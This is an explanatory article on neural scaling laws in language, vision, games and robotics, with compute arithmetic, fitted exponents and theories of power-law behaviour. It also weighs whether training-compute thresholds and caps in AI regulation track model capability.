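# Scaling laws across domains and whether compute thresholds limit AI capability

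## What is a scaling law, and why do regulators count computing operations?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a neural network's error from its size, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used in training. The best-known scaling laws describe language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have written rules that apply only to models trained with more than a stated number of computing operations, and some proposals would forbid training above such a threshold. The case for these rules is based largely on scaling laws.

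A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs it through a long series of multiplications and additions with the parameters, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a computer compares that output with the token that did come next and adjusts the parameters slightly to give that token a higher probability next time. The loss measures how far off the predictions are. For language models, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 means the right token typically got a probability of about 14%, compared with about 17% at a loss of 1.8.

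The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a processor for AI data centres with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week.

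### Six operations per parameter per token

Anyone who knows a language model's size and the length of its training text can estimate its training compute on the back of an envelope. To predict one token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a prediction costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how each parameter ought to change, and this costs roughly twice as much as the prediction, or 4 FLOP per parameter. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute C is then

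C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the rule this way in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They left out the operations that compare the tokens of a passage with one another, which are a small share of the total unless the passages are very long for the size of the model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues counted the operations layer by layer for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. Their totals were close to 6ND, ranging from 1% below to 10% above it.

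Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405×10^9) × (15.6×10^12) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports the same figure. The hardware gives a second way to estimate it. Meta used up to about 16,000 chips, each doing some 400 trillion useful operations per second, and at that rate 3.8×10^25 operations take a little over two months. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15×10^23 operations; *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14×10^23. Meta's run used about 120 times as many operations.

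In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network processes each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) follows the usual practice of counting only those active parameters as N.

### Power laws and their exponents

In a power law, every tenfold increase in one quantity shrinks another by the same factor, and the relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Loss cannot shrink all the way to zero, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, however good the model. A sensible law for loss therefore has a floor:

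L = E + k/C^γ

Here E is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability of the text itself. Everything above E is the reducible loss. The constant k sets its size, and the exponent γ determines how quickly it falls as compute grows. If γ is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving it would take about a million times the compute. If γ is 0.178, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and about 50 times the compute halves it. In both cases, each further reduction of the same size takes many times more compute than the one before.

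Kaplan and colleagues fitted the first influential laws of this kind for language, on models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They got exponents of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. They noted that the curve must flatten eventually, but their formulas have no floor, so the 0.050 applies to the whole loss and not just the reducible part above a floor. Exponents are comparable only if they belong to the same formula. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, compared Kaplan's compute exponent, which they give as 0.057, with the 0.178 that follows from later work by Hoffmann's group. They traced most of this threefold difference to the missing floor, the small size of Kaplan's models, and the omission of the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers) from Kaplan's counts.

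The later work is the Chinchilla study, after the model that came out of it. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and split the reducible loss in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The A term is the penalty for having a network of limited size. The B term is the penalty for having trained it on a limited amount of text. Their fitted version was

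L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

These numbers still circulate, and they are slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's graphs and fitted the formula again. They got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Part of the gap came from rounding the exponents for publication. The rest arose because the fitting program stopped before it reached the best answer, as the DeepMind team confirmed. The corrected constants are still not very precise (B has a standard error of 1,293), but they imply that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. The published fit had implied about 70.

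That ratio was the practical point of the study. For a fixed budget C, a larger network means fewer tokens, since 6ND has to stay the same. The best split is the one where shifting a little compute either way would not lower the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) solves for this split and shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C to the power (α − β)/(α + β). Because α and β are nearly equal, that exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes with scale. With ten times the compute, the model should be about three times as large and trained on about three times as much text. Kaplan's group had recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times.

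DeepMind tested its advice against its own earlier model, Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about the same compute to train and did better across a wide range of tests. According to the corrected formula, Gopher did worse because it had too little training data for its size. Its reducible loss is about 0.18, of which 0.05 comes from limited size and 0.13 from limited data. Chinchilla's is about 0.16, split nearly equally between the two.

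So loss depends on how a developer uses compute, as well as on how much. Many developers now deliberately depart from the Chinchilla ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss with a fixed amount of training compute, and that a smaller model trained on far more tokens costs less to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter, which took about 1.7×10^24 FLOP. The corrected formula gives it a reducible loss of about 0.20, which is worse than Chinchilla's despite three times the compute. The formula's constants reflect DeepMind's data and methods in 2022, so this result doesn't establish that Qwen3-8B is actually worse. It does show that a model trained with more compute can have a higher loss even when the scaling law holds perfectly.

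None of these formulas follows from an accepted theory. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why the loss of language models follows a power law. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), a survey of more than 50 studies, cautions that the laws do not always hold for other architectures and training methods.

Still, there is some reason to trust scaling laws as forecasting tools. Before training its 405-billion-parameter model, Meta's Llama Team trained small models on budgets between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, fitted a scaling law to the results, and extrapolated to a budget 3,800 times the largest of those. The fitted law put the best model size at 402 billion parameters, close to the size Meta built. The team also predicted the model's score on a set of school science questions by relating compute to the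 probability the model gave the right answer, and then that probability to the share of questions answered correctly. The forecast was only slightly too low.

### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators who want to examine powerful AI models before release need a way to identify them in advance. Tests of ability require a finished model, but training compute can be estimated earlier because the developer has to plan the run. Heim and Koessler emphasise this advantage in probably the fullest defence of the approach. Compute is also expensive enough that a high threshold exempts most universities and small firms. On their rather optimistic assumption of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. Cloud providers and other outsiders can check the amount of compute without seeing the model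 or its data. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold, without changing its methods, gets a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler argue that more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Scaling laws cover only the first link. The other two are looser, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". The EU's AI Act turns this reasoning into a legal presumption that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" unless its provider shows otherwise. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release. They add that compute has become less closely related to capability, partly because developers now get large gains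 from work done after the main training run.

### Three claims about compute

People who argue about compute rules often treat three different claims as one. The most basic is that compute predicts capability, so the number of operations that went into a model roughly indicates how well it will perform. This claim is statistical, so it can be true of models in general but fail badly for a particular model or skill.

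The claim that a compute threshold picks out the models worth examining is a separate one. A threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties such as reporting or testing begin. Heim and Koessler want it to serve as an "initial filter", with closer tests used to decide what the developer must then do. A filter can work on a fairly rough correlation if most of the models an inspector would want to see are above the threshold. Its mistakes are also tolerable, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, and the regulator can bring a dangerous model below it under the rules by another route, if the law provides one.

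The claim that a compute cap limits what AI can do is much stronger. A cap is a legal ban on training any model with more than a set amount of compute. It keeps a dangerous capability out of the world only if nobody can reach that capability with less compute, by any method, for as long as the cap lasts. A single small model with the capability would refute the claim, but would count as only one miss against a threshold. Defenders of caps can instead make the weaker claim that a cap delays the capability, and then the argument is about how long the delay lasts.

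Both instruments run into difficulty over time because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same loss with fewer operations. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If better methods have halved the compute needed for a given result since that year, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 2×10^25 FLOP of effective compute. A cap limits the operations a developer may use, but effective compute can still grow as methods improve.

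## In which fields outside language have scaling laws been found?

Three years before Kaplan's scaling laws for text, a team at the Chinese company Baidu found scaling laws for neural networks by measuring how error falls with more training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Other groups have since fitted power laws to video, mathematics, games, robots, driving, weather forecasts, molecules and proteins. The curves usually have the same general shape, but the exponents and the quality of the evidence vary a great deal.

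### Translation, speech and photographs

From 2015 on, scattered papers reported power laws between error and the amount of data, as *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) recounts. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu made the first broad comparison in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They cut each training set into pieces, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the network that made the fewest errors on held-back data for each piece. The search took roughly 50 years of processor time. Because the network could grow with the data, the results show the benefit of more data when the developer also picks a suitable model size.

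The translation experiments used 4.5 million pairs of German and English sentences and measured the share of wrong tokens. The error fell with an exponent of 0.128, so ten times the data removes about a quarter of it. The speech experiments used 11,940 hours of recordings and measured the error in characters. The exponent was 0.299, so ten times the data halves the error. Two quite different speech networks gave the same exponent to within 1%. The image experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with 1 to 800 photographs per category and networks of 89,000 to 121 million parameters. The exponent was 0.309. The exponents were lowest for language, at about 0.066 for models that predict words and 0.094 for models that predict single characters.

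The power law covers only the middle of the curve. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the image networks did little better than guessing. With enough data, error should eventually stop falling, because some photographs are mislabeled and some recordings are unintelligible, but the team had enough data to reach that floor only on toy problems.

Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs and training methods lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. For the character models, one training algorithm gave about 5% less error than another, with nearly the same exponent. Because the curve is so flat, getting the same 5% cut from more data would take about 1.7 times as much data at any scale. Effective compute relies on the same property, since it treats a better method as a fixed multiplier on a developer's resources.

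### Generating images, video and mathematics

The Baidu team used a different kind of network for each field. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) instead used the transformer, the design behind modern language models, for everything. They turned each image into a row-by-row sequence of colour values and trained the network to predict each value from the ones before it, as a language model predicts the next token. They could then measure loss the same way for every type of data and fit the same formula, a power law plus a floor.

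The images were photographs from a set of about 100 million, shrunk to three sizes. The compute exponent was 0.19 at 8×8 pixels, 0.16 at 16×16 and 0.10 at 32×32, so ten times the compute removes about 35% of the reducible loss for the smallest images but only 21% for the largest. The exponent was 0.14 for video, based on about 700,000 clips totaling about 100 hours, and 0.17 for computer-generated mathematics problems.

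The points lie close to the fitted curves, except for very small networks on video and on the larger images. Henighan and colleagues fitted loss separately against model size and compute. Both fits estimate the same loss floor, so comparing the two estimates is a stricter check. For images they agree almost exactly (3.12 and 3.13 at 8×8 pixels, 2.20 and 2.21 at 32×32), but for mathematics they are 0.28 and 0.14. The team suspects this gap comes from a training setting that slows models down early and helps them later. A floor that is uncertain by a factor of two makes the exponent uncertain too, because a change in one can offset a change in the other when fitting the curve.

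Two of their side experiments bear on whether loss is a good guide to ability. In the first, they further trained image-generating networks to recognise the objects in ImageNet. Recognition kept improving with network size, again along a power law, even at sizes where the loss for generating images had almost stopped falling. So a flat loss curve does not prove that a model has stopped learning useful things. In the second, they tested the mathematics models on problems harder than any in the training data. A model's performance on these depended almost entirely on its performance on problems like those in its training data. Larger models did better on both, but size brought no extra ability to go beyond the training data.

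### Recognising images, and running out of them

Most practical vision systems recognise images rather than generate them. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google trained transformers to label photographs, then tested how well each could learn ImageNet's categories from either ten examples per category or the full training set. They varied model size from 5 million to 2 billion parameters, training data from 1 million to 3 billion images, and compute by a factor of more than 10,000.

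For a stretch of about a hundredfold in compute, the best models follow a plain power law. Outside it the curve flattens at both ends, so the team used a formula with two extra constants:

error = a × (C + d)^−b + c

The constant c is the floor. The constant d accounts for models with almost no training, which still get some answers right by always naming the most common category. A good fit is less impressive with four adjustable constants than with two. The fit was visibly poor on one test set of cats and dogs, and Zhai and colleagues remark that "maybe the models are not ideal or the law is not universal".

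The paper's tables also include a clear case in which more training compute made a model worse because it had too little data. A network of 303 million parameters, trained on only 30 million images, got 72.2% right on ImageNet with ten examples per category after 400,000 steps, or about 55 passes through the images. After ten times as many steps, it got 67.2%. With 3 billion images, the same network improved from 76.8% to 81.5% over the same number of steps. In both cases, the developer would have reported ten times the training compute.

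Even very large collections of images may be too small for the largest networks. When Zhai and colleagues increased their training data from 1 billion to 3 billion images, their largest models improved but small models did not. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), a study of models for satellite images, concludes from this work that data is still the limiting factor in vision. It adds that satellite images may scale differently because they come from many sensors and kinds of terrain.

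### Board games

A program that learns by playing against itself has no such shortage, since it makes its own data. One example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go. It uses a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves, then searches possible continuations to pick one. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained small versions of AlphaZero on two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They trained each version six times, which produced 1,326 programs for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago, and matched the programs for each game against one another.

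Game-playing AI has no obvious loss to measure, so researchers used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player's Elo rating is r = 400 × log10(γ), where γ is the player's strength, and player i's expected score against player j is γi/(γi + γj). If ratings rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then strength is a power law in compute. Earlier researchers had published such straight lines without noticing that they were scaling laws.

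Neumann and Gros found that playing strength grows as compute to the power 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago. Ten times the compute adds 220 rating points, so the stronger player should score about 78% against the weaker one. Strength also grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, if training lasts long enough. They cannot explain why the exponents are so close in two such different games, or why Jones's earlier experiments on the game of Hex imply a much higher compute exponent of about 1.3.

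In a game with a best possible strategy, a scaling law has to stop once play is perfect, and that can happen with very little compute. Connect Four is a solved game, so Neumann and Gros could test their networks against a program that never makes a mistake. The largest networks came within ten rating points of that program, and adding more parameters after that made no difference. An early trial on a desktop computer with four processor cores already showed a clear trend.

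They also tried the usual measure, the network's loss on positions with known solutions, but it predicted playing strength poorly. In this field, then, compute and ability are regularly linked, and the link does not depend on loss. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) extends the work to Oware and checkers and reports that all four games follow power laws "either partially or fully".

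### Video games and the choice of yardstick

Performance is harder to measure in video games. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of StarPilot, a shooting game in which the player gets one point for each enemy and ten for reaching the end of the level. A player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but little more to score 15 or 20. The scoring rules therefore cause bumps in a graph of score against compute.

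The study solves this by measuring performance in units of compute. It defines a trained player's intrinsic performance as the least compute with which a network of any size in the same family can reach the same score. If averaging 10 points takes at least 10^15 operations, then every player that averages 10 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15. This definition guarantees that intrinsic performance is proportional to compute when the developer picks the best model size, so that relationship is not evidence that skill at video games follows a power law in compute.

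What the team could test was how intrinsic performance I depends on the number of parameters N and the number of steps of play G:

I^−β = (Nc/N)^αN + (Gc/G)^αG

Hilton and colleagues tested a scaling law for game-playing networks that has the same form as the laws for text, with steps of play in place of tokens. They used three games from the Procgen set, a one-on-one version of the battle game Dota 2, and a toy task of naming handwritten digits. The Procgen networks ranged from 1/64 to 8 times the normal size. The formula closely matched the learning curves after an initial period of training.

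Hilton and colleagues estimated how fast the best model size should grow with the compute budget. The exponent was 0.40 to 0.65 for Procgen, about 0.76 for Dota 2, and 0.66 to 0.80 for the digits, compared with about 0.50 for text in DeepMind's Chinchilla study. Henighan's group had found about 0.7 for images, video and mathematics, and AlphaZero gives 0.62 or 0.63. These gaps may come from how the models were trained rather than from differences between fields, since Kaplan's group also got 0.73 for text before more careful training brought the figure down to 0.50. Hilton and colleagues used one training run per model and took readings along the way, a shortcut the Chinchilla study had warned about, and they say their exponents are uncertain.

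Such errors are too small to explain why, for the same compute, the best network for the Procgen games or Dota 2 is smaller than the best network for generating text or images, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. A rule of thumb about model size in one field can be badly wrong in another, even if both follow power laws.

### Robots

Most of the evidence on scaling laws in robotics comes from papers written for other purposes. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) reviewed 327 papers on large models for robots and found that about 13% reported success rates at several amounts of data, model size or compute. In most of the tasks, a robot arm picks things up and puts them down, on a tabletop or in a kitchen. Sartor and Thompson extracted 424 series of results, of which 214 had at least three points, and fitted a power law with a floor to the failure rate in each.

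The average exponent was 0.276 for data (95% confidence interval 0.236 to 0.317), 0.246 for model size (0.155 to 0.337) and 0.141 for compute (0.093 to 0.189). The medians are lower, at 0.217, 0.172 and 0.105 respectively. At the median exponents, halving the part of the failure rate above the floor takes about 24 times the data, 56 times the parameters, or 736 times the compute.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. Many of the series have only two or three points. A power law with a floor has three adjustable constants, so it can often pass through three points exactly, whatever process produced them, while a straight line has two and usually can't. This weakens what Sartor and Thompson take as strong support for a power law, which is that the median fit explains 93% of the variation for data, compared with 60% for a straight line. The averages also leave out the roughly one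 series in eight whose exponent fell outside the range from 0 to 1, including any in which more resources made the robot worse. The published record probably favours success as well, because Sartor and Thompson note that researchers tend to leave out tasks on which their robots failed completely.

For compute, all 24 series come from a single paper, in which models were trained for different numbers of passes through the data. Sartor and Thompson estimated the operations from the hardware and the training time. The compute exponent therefore measures only the effect of longer training, not the effect of spending more on a larger model and more data together. They also conclude that training from scratch makes better use of compute than fine-tuning, with exponents of 0.304 and 0.109. In their table, however, the four series for training from scratch have the same mean, median and interval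 as the four series for kitchen tasks. They are evidently the same series, so the difference could be due to the kitchen tasks rather than to training from scratch.

The best-supported result is probably that extra data helps more on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones. The data exponent was 0.389 for tasks the robot had seen in training and 0.155 for tasks it had not, so ten times the data would cut reducible failures by 59% on familiar tasks and 30% on unfamiliar ones. The kind of data seems to matter too. Sartor and Thompson cite experiments by Lin and colleagues, who varied the number of different objects and rooms in the training data for robot policies and found exponents of 0.446 to 0.844. Lin's group concluded that variety matters more than the number of demonstrations.

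Data is scarce in robotics because a person usually has to steer the robot through each demonstration, and each robot can record at most 24 hours of demonstrations a day. The largest dataset Sartor and Thompson mention has 2.5 million episodes. Simulated robots can practise without limit, so more compute can produce more data, but skills learned in simulation often fail in the real world.

### The exponents side by side

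The table gives the main exponents, with the corrected Chinchilla fit for text included for comparison. An empty cell means the fits in that row did not cover that quantity.

| Field | What the exponent applies to | Floor in the formula? | Size | Data | Compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Loss | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.18 | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | No | | 0.128 | | Hestness and colleagues |
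| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | No | | 0.299 | | Hestness and colleagues |
| Photographs | First guess wrong | No | | 0.309 | | Hestness and colleagues |
| Photographs | All of five guesses wrong | No | | 0.488 | | Hestness and colleagues |
| Generating 8×8 images | Loss | Yes | 0.24 | | 0.19 | Henighan and colleagues |
| Generating 32×32 images | Loss | Yes | 0.13 | | 0.10 | Henighan and colleagues |
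| Generating video | Loss | Yes | 0.24 | | 0.14 | Henighan and colleagues |
| Mathematics problems | Loss | Yes | 0.16 | | 0.17 | Henighan and colleagues |
| Connect Four | Playing strength | No | 0.88 | | 0.55 | Neumann and Gros |
| Pentago | Playing strength | No | 0.87 | | 0.55 | Neumann and Gros |
| Robot tasks (averages) | Failure rate | Yes | 0.246 | 0.276 | 0.141 | Sartor and Thompson |

The exponents in a column don't reliably show which field scales faster, because they also depend on how performance is measured. The two rows for photographs use the same networks and images, but the exponent rises from 0.309 to 0.488 when an answer counts as correct if it is among the network's five best guesses, instead of only its first. The board-game exponents are even less comparable with the others, because they describe how strength grows rather than how error shrinks.

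The fitted exponent depends as much on whether the formula includes a floor, an error that more data can't remove, as on the metric. For translation, Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of 0.128 when they let the network grow with the data and fitted no floor. When they fixed the network's size and added a floor, they found exponents of 0.30 and 0.36 on the same data.

Sartor and Thompson report that robots improve notably faster with scale than language models do, but they compare their own exponents, which come from a formula with a floor, with Kaplan's, which come from one without. Their compute exponent for robots, 0.141, is lower than the 0.18 of the Chinchilla fit in the table. Because the robot exponent describes failure rate and the language exponent describes loss, this doesn't show that language models improve faster, but there is no good evidence that robots do.

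### Why power laws keep appearing

Classical statistics predicts power laws, but with the wrong exponents. If someone estimates the bias of a coin from m tosses, the error shrinks as m to the power −0.5. Much of the older learning theory that Hestness and colleagues review gives exponents of −0.5 or −1. They measured exponents mostly between −0.07 and −0.35, so real networks improve with more data far more slowly than the theory predicts.

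One of them starts from the dimension of the data. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but a much shorter list of numbers (the angle of the head, the direction of the light and so on) might describe most of what varies between one such photograph and the next. If d numbers are enough, the photographs lie on a d-dimensional surface within the huge space of possible images. Spread D training examples evenly over that surface, and the distance from a new photograph to its nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the network's error is proportional to that distance, then

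error ∝ D^(−1/d)

Ten times as many examples cut the error by 90% in one dimension but by only 21% in ten. A network that interpolates smoothly between examples does better, with an exponent of at least 2/d instead of 1/d, but the exponent still falls as the number of dimensions, d, rises. The same reasoning applies to model size, because a network with more parameters can divide the surface into smaller patches.

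On this account, the exponent should depend on the data and hardly at all on the network's design, which is what Hestness's group saw. More complicated data should give smaller exponents, and Henighan's exponents do fall from 0.19 to 0.10 as the images get larger, though nobody measured the dimension of those images independently. The robot results fit less well because the compute exponent ranged from 0.085 to 0.236 depending on the fine-tuning method, but with six series per method the confidence intervals overlap. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) states that arguments of this general type rigorously explain the power law but not the floor.

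The rival explanation attributes the power law to differences in how often skills are needed. Suppose a task consists of many separate skills, and the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^−(1+a). A network with room for n skills learns the n most common ones. Its remaining error comes from the rarer skills, whose total frequency is proportional to n^−a. If n is proportional to the number of parameters, the error is a power law in model size with exponent a.

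Error scales slightly differently with data. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, then D training examples are enough to learn a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(1+a)). The error then falls as a power of D with exponent a/(1+a), which is always smaller than a.

The explanation requires frequencies that follow a power law. Word frequencies do. The hundredth most common word in a long text appears very roughly a hundredth as often as the most common one, a pattern known as Zipf's law. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* shows that the frequencies of board game positions also follow a power law. A toy game with ten possible moves at every turn illustrates why. If the players move at random, each of the 10 positions after one move occurs in a tenth of all games, and each of the 100 positions after two moves occurs in a hundredth. So a position that ranks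 around hundredth occurs in about one game in a hundred. The toy game's frequencies fall in steps because all positions at the same depth are equally common, but the rules of a real game smooth out the steps.

The two explanations lead to different measurable predictions. If frequency is the cause, the exponent for data should be smaller than the one for model size. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, the size exponent is 0.348, which would imply 0.258 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366. The data exponents in Kaplan's text results and the robot averages are also higher than predicted. This counts against the simplest version of the frequency account, but that version makes the crude assumption that every skill takes the same number of examples, and a better assumption could change the predicted exponent.

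In the simple form of the dimension account, the two exponents are equal, so the best model size grows as the square root of compute in every field. Hilton and colleagues call this an intriguing conjecture and describe their own results as inconclusive. The Chinchilla result for text agrees with the conjecture.

The frequency account also implies that a network acquires each skill suddenly, and that the total error looks smooth only because it averages over many skills. Sartor and Thompson found robots that went from never succeeding at a task to succeeding sometimes, in 10 of 125 series on model size and 18 of 275 on data. This is weak evidence of sudden learning, because a robot that reaches for the cup and just misses scores the same zero as one that doesn't move. Henighan's group found that the loss on a single image falls with model size in the same way as the average over all images.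 That is compatible with sudden learning, because a single 32×32 image involves 3,072 separate predictions, enough to hide many small jumps.

Both accounts may be right, for different data. Neither yet lets anyone calculate the exponent for a new field in advance, so a developer still has to train a series of models and measure it.

### How far the fits can be trusted

Many of these fits cover a narrow range. Hestness's training sets span a factor of 100 to 1,000, and half of the robotics series that vary the amount of data span a factor of ten or less. Over a factor of ten, several kinds of curve look much alike. Hestness and colleagues mention an earlier image recognition study in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, where they would have expected a power law.

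A better test of a scaling law is whether it predicts results that were not used to fit it. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025), which studies models that link images to captions, fits its curves only to runs below a chosen compute budget, so the runs that used more compute can check the extrapolation. The fit to robot failure rates at three sizes has no held-out results to check it against.

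There is also a subtler bias in how researchers check their results. When Hestness's language models began to do worse than the power law predicted, the team treated this as a sign of poor settings and searched for better ones, which closed a good part of the gap. This is reasonable if the law describes the best achievable error. But researchers who look for mistakes only when a result misses the predicted line will report more power laws than there really are.

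There are still exceptions to these scaling laws. The survey by Sengupta and colleagues describes cases in which performance gets worse before it gets better as scale increases. It also covers models trained on several types of data, which compete for the network's capacity in small models but improve performance on one another in larger ones. A scaling law fitted only to the small models would therefore give misleading predictions for the larger ones. In models that combine vision and language, a larger vision component sometimes lowers performance, apparently because data quality and the match between pictures and text matter more. On some protein tasks, performance stops improving as models get larger.

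Finally, most of the experiments are tiny compared with the thresholds in compute rules. The robotics experiments that varied compute used between 4.4×10^16 and 1.1×10^19 FLOP. The largest used about a millionth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's presumption begins, and nobody knows whether the same curve would hold at that scale.

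## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Training compute predicts loss fairly well within one family of models, but users and regulators care about what a model can do. Many abilities improve steadily as loss falls, but some appear late and quickly, and some get worse.

A model can learn a task with little change in its loss, partly because loss is an average over every token in a text, while a task usually depends on a few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns to add, so the probability it gives to the right answer rises from 1% to 100%. The loss on those tokens drops by 4.6, but the average loss drops by less than 0.0005, which is too little to see on a graph.

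The way a test awards points can also turn steady progress into a jump in scores. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

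In 2022, Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities that larger models have but small models lack, and that therefore couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* that many of these jumps in ability came from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the ten-token example. The same models improve smoothly on a test that gives partial credit.

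Later work partly supports both views. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that a different way of scoring removes some jumps, but that other abilities remain "stubbornly emergent". *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also reports that better metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. Even where the scoring explains a jump, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice, since a program with one wrong line often doesn't run.

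### How often a task follows a simple law

To find out how common irregular scaling is, Lourie and colleagues went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, whose title announces that language models "scale reliably" on such tasks. In the best case, the score y on a task depends on the loss x on held-back text in a simple way:

y = a × exp(c × x) + b

The constants a, b and c differ from task to task. If the formula holds, a graph of y against exp(c × x) is a straight line, which a developer can extend to larger models. Lourie and colleagues found this pattern in 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, the score fell as loss improved, changed direction partway, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up. Most of these 28 tasks are fairly well known, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most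 plausible continuation of a passage.

The same task can also scale differently in different research groups' experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues (2025) on ten tasks that both groups used, taking 200 snapshots of Magnusson's models, which have 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Gadre's scores change direction as loss falls, while Magnusson's fit a scaling law cleanly. The two groups used different network designs, question formats and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, Magnusson's models show no trend because they cover too narrow a range of loss to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues left one task out of their analysis because the software behind at least some of Gadre's results had the wrong answer key.

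So the 39% partly reflects how researchers currently run these tests. A wider range of models or better test design would probably make some of the irregular tasks look regular. Still, developers can't assume that a straight line will predict performance on a task they haven't checked.

Loss is also less objective than it looks, because it depends on the text used to measure it. Gadre's group trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, two public collections of text. When loss is measured on C4, both groups of models show the same relationship between loss and score on HellaSwag. When it is measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seem to score much better for the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, switching between these two measuring texts reverses which training collection looks better.

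This problem mostly disappears if the training data stays the same. Several groups have found that two models with the same loss then tend to get the same scores, even if one is larger and the other trained for longer. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which this held even when the network design and the method of splitting text into tokens changed.

### Scaling laws with bends

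Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change slope. With one bend, it is

y = a + b × x^(−c0) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c1 × f)

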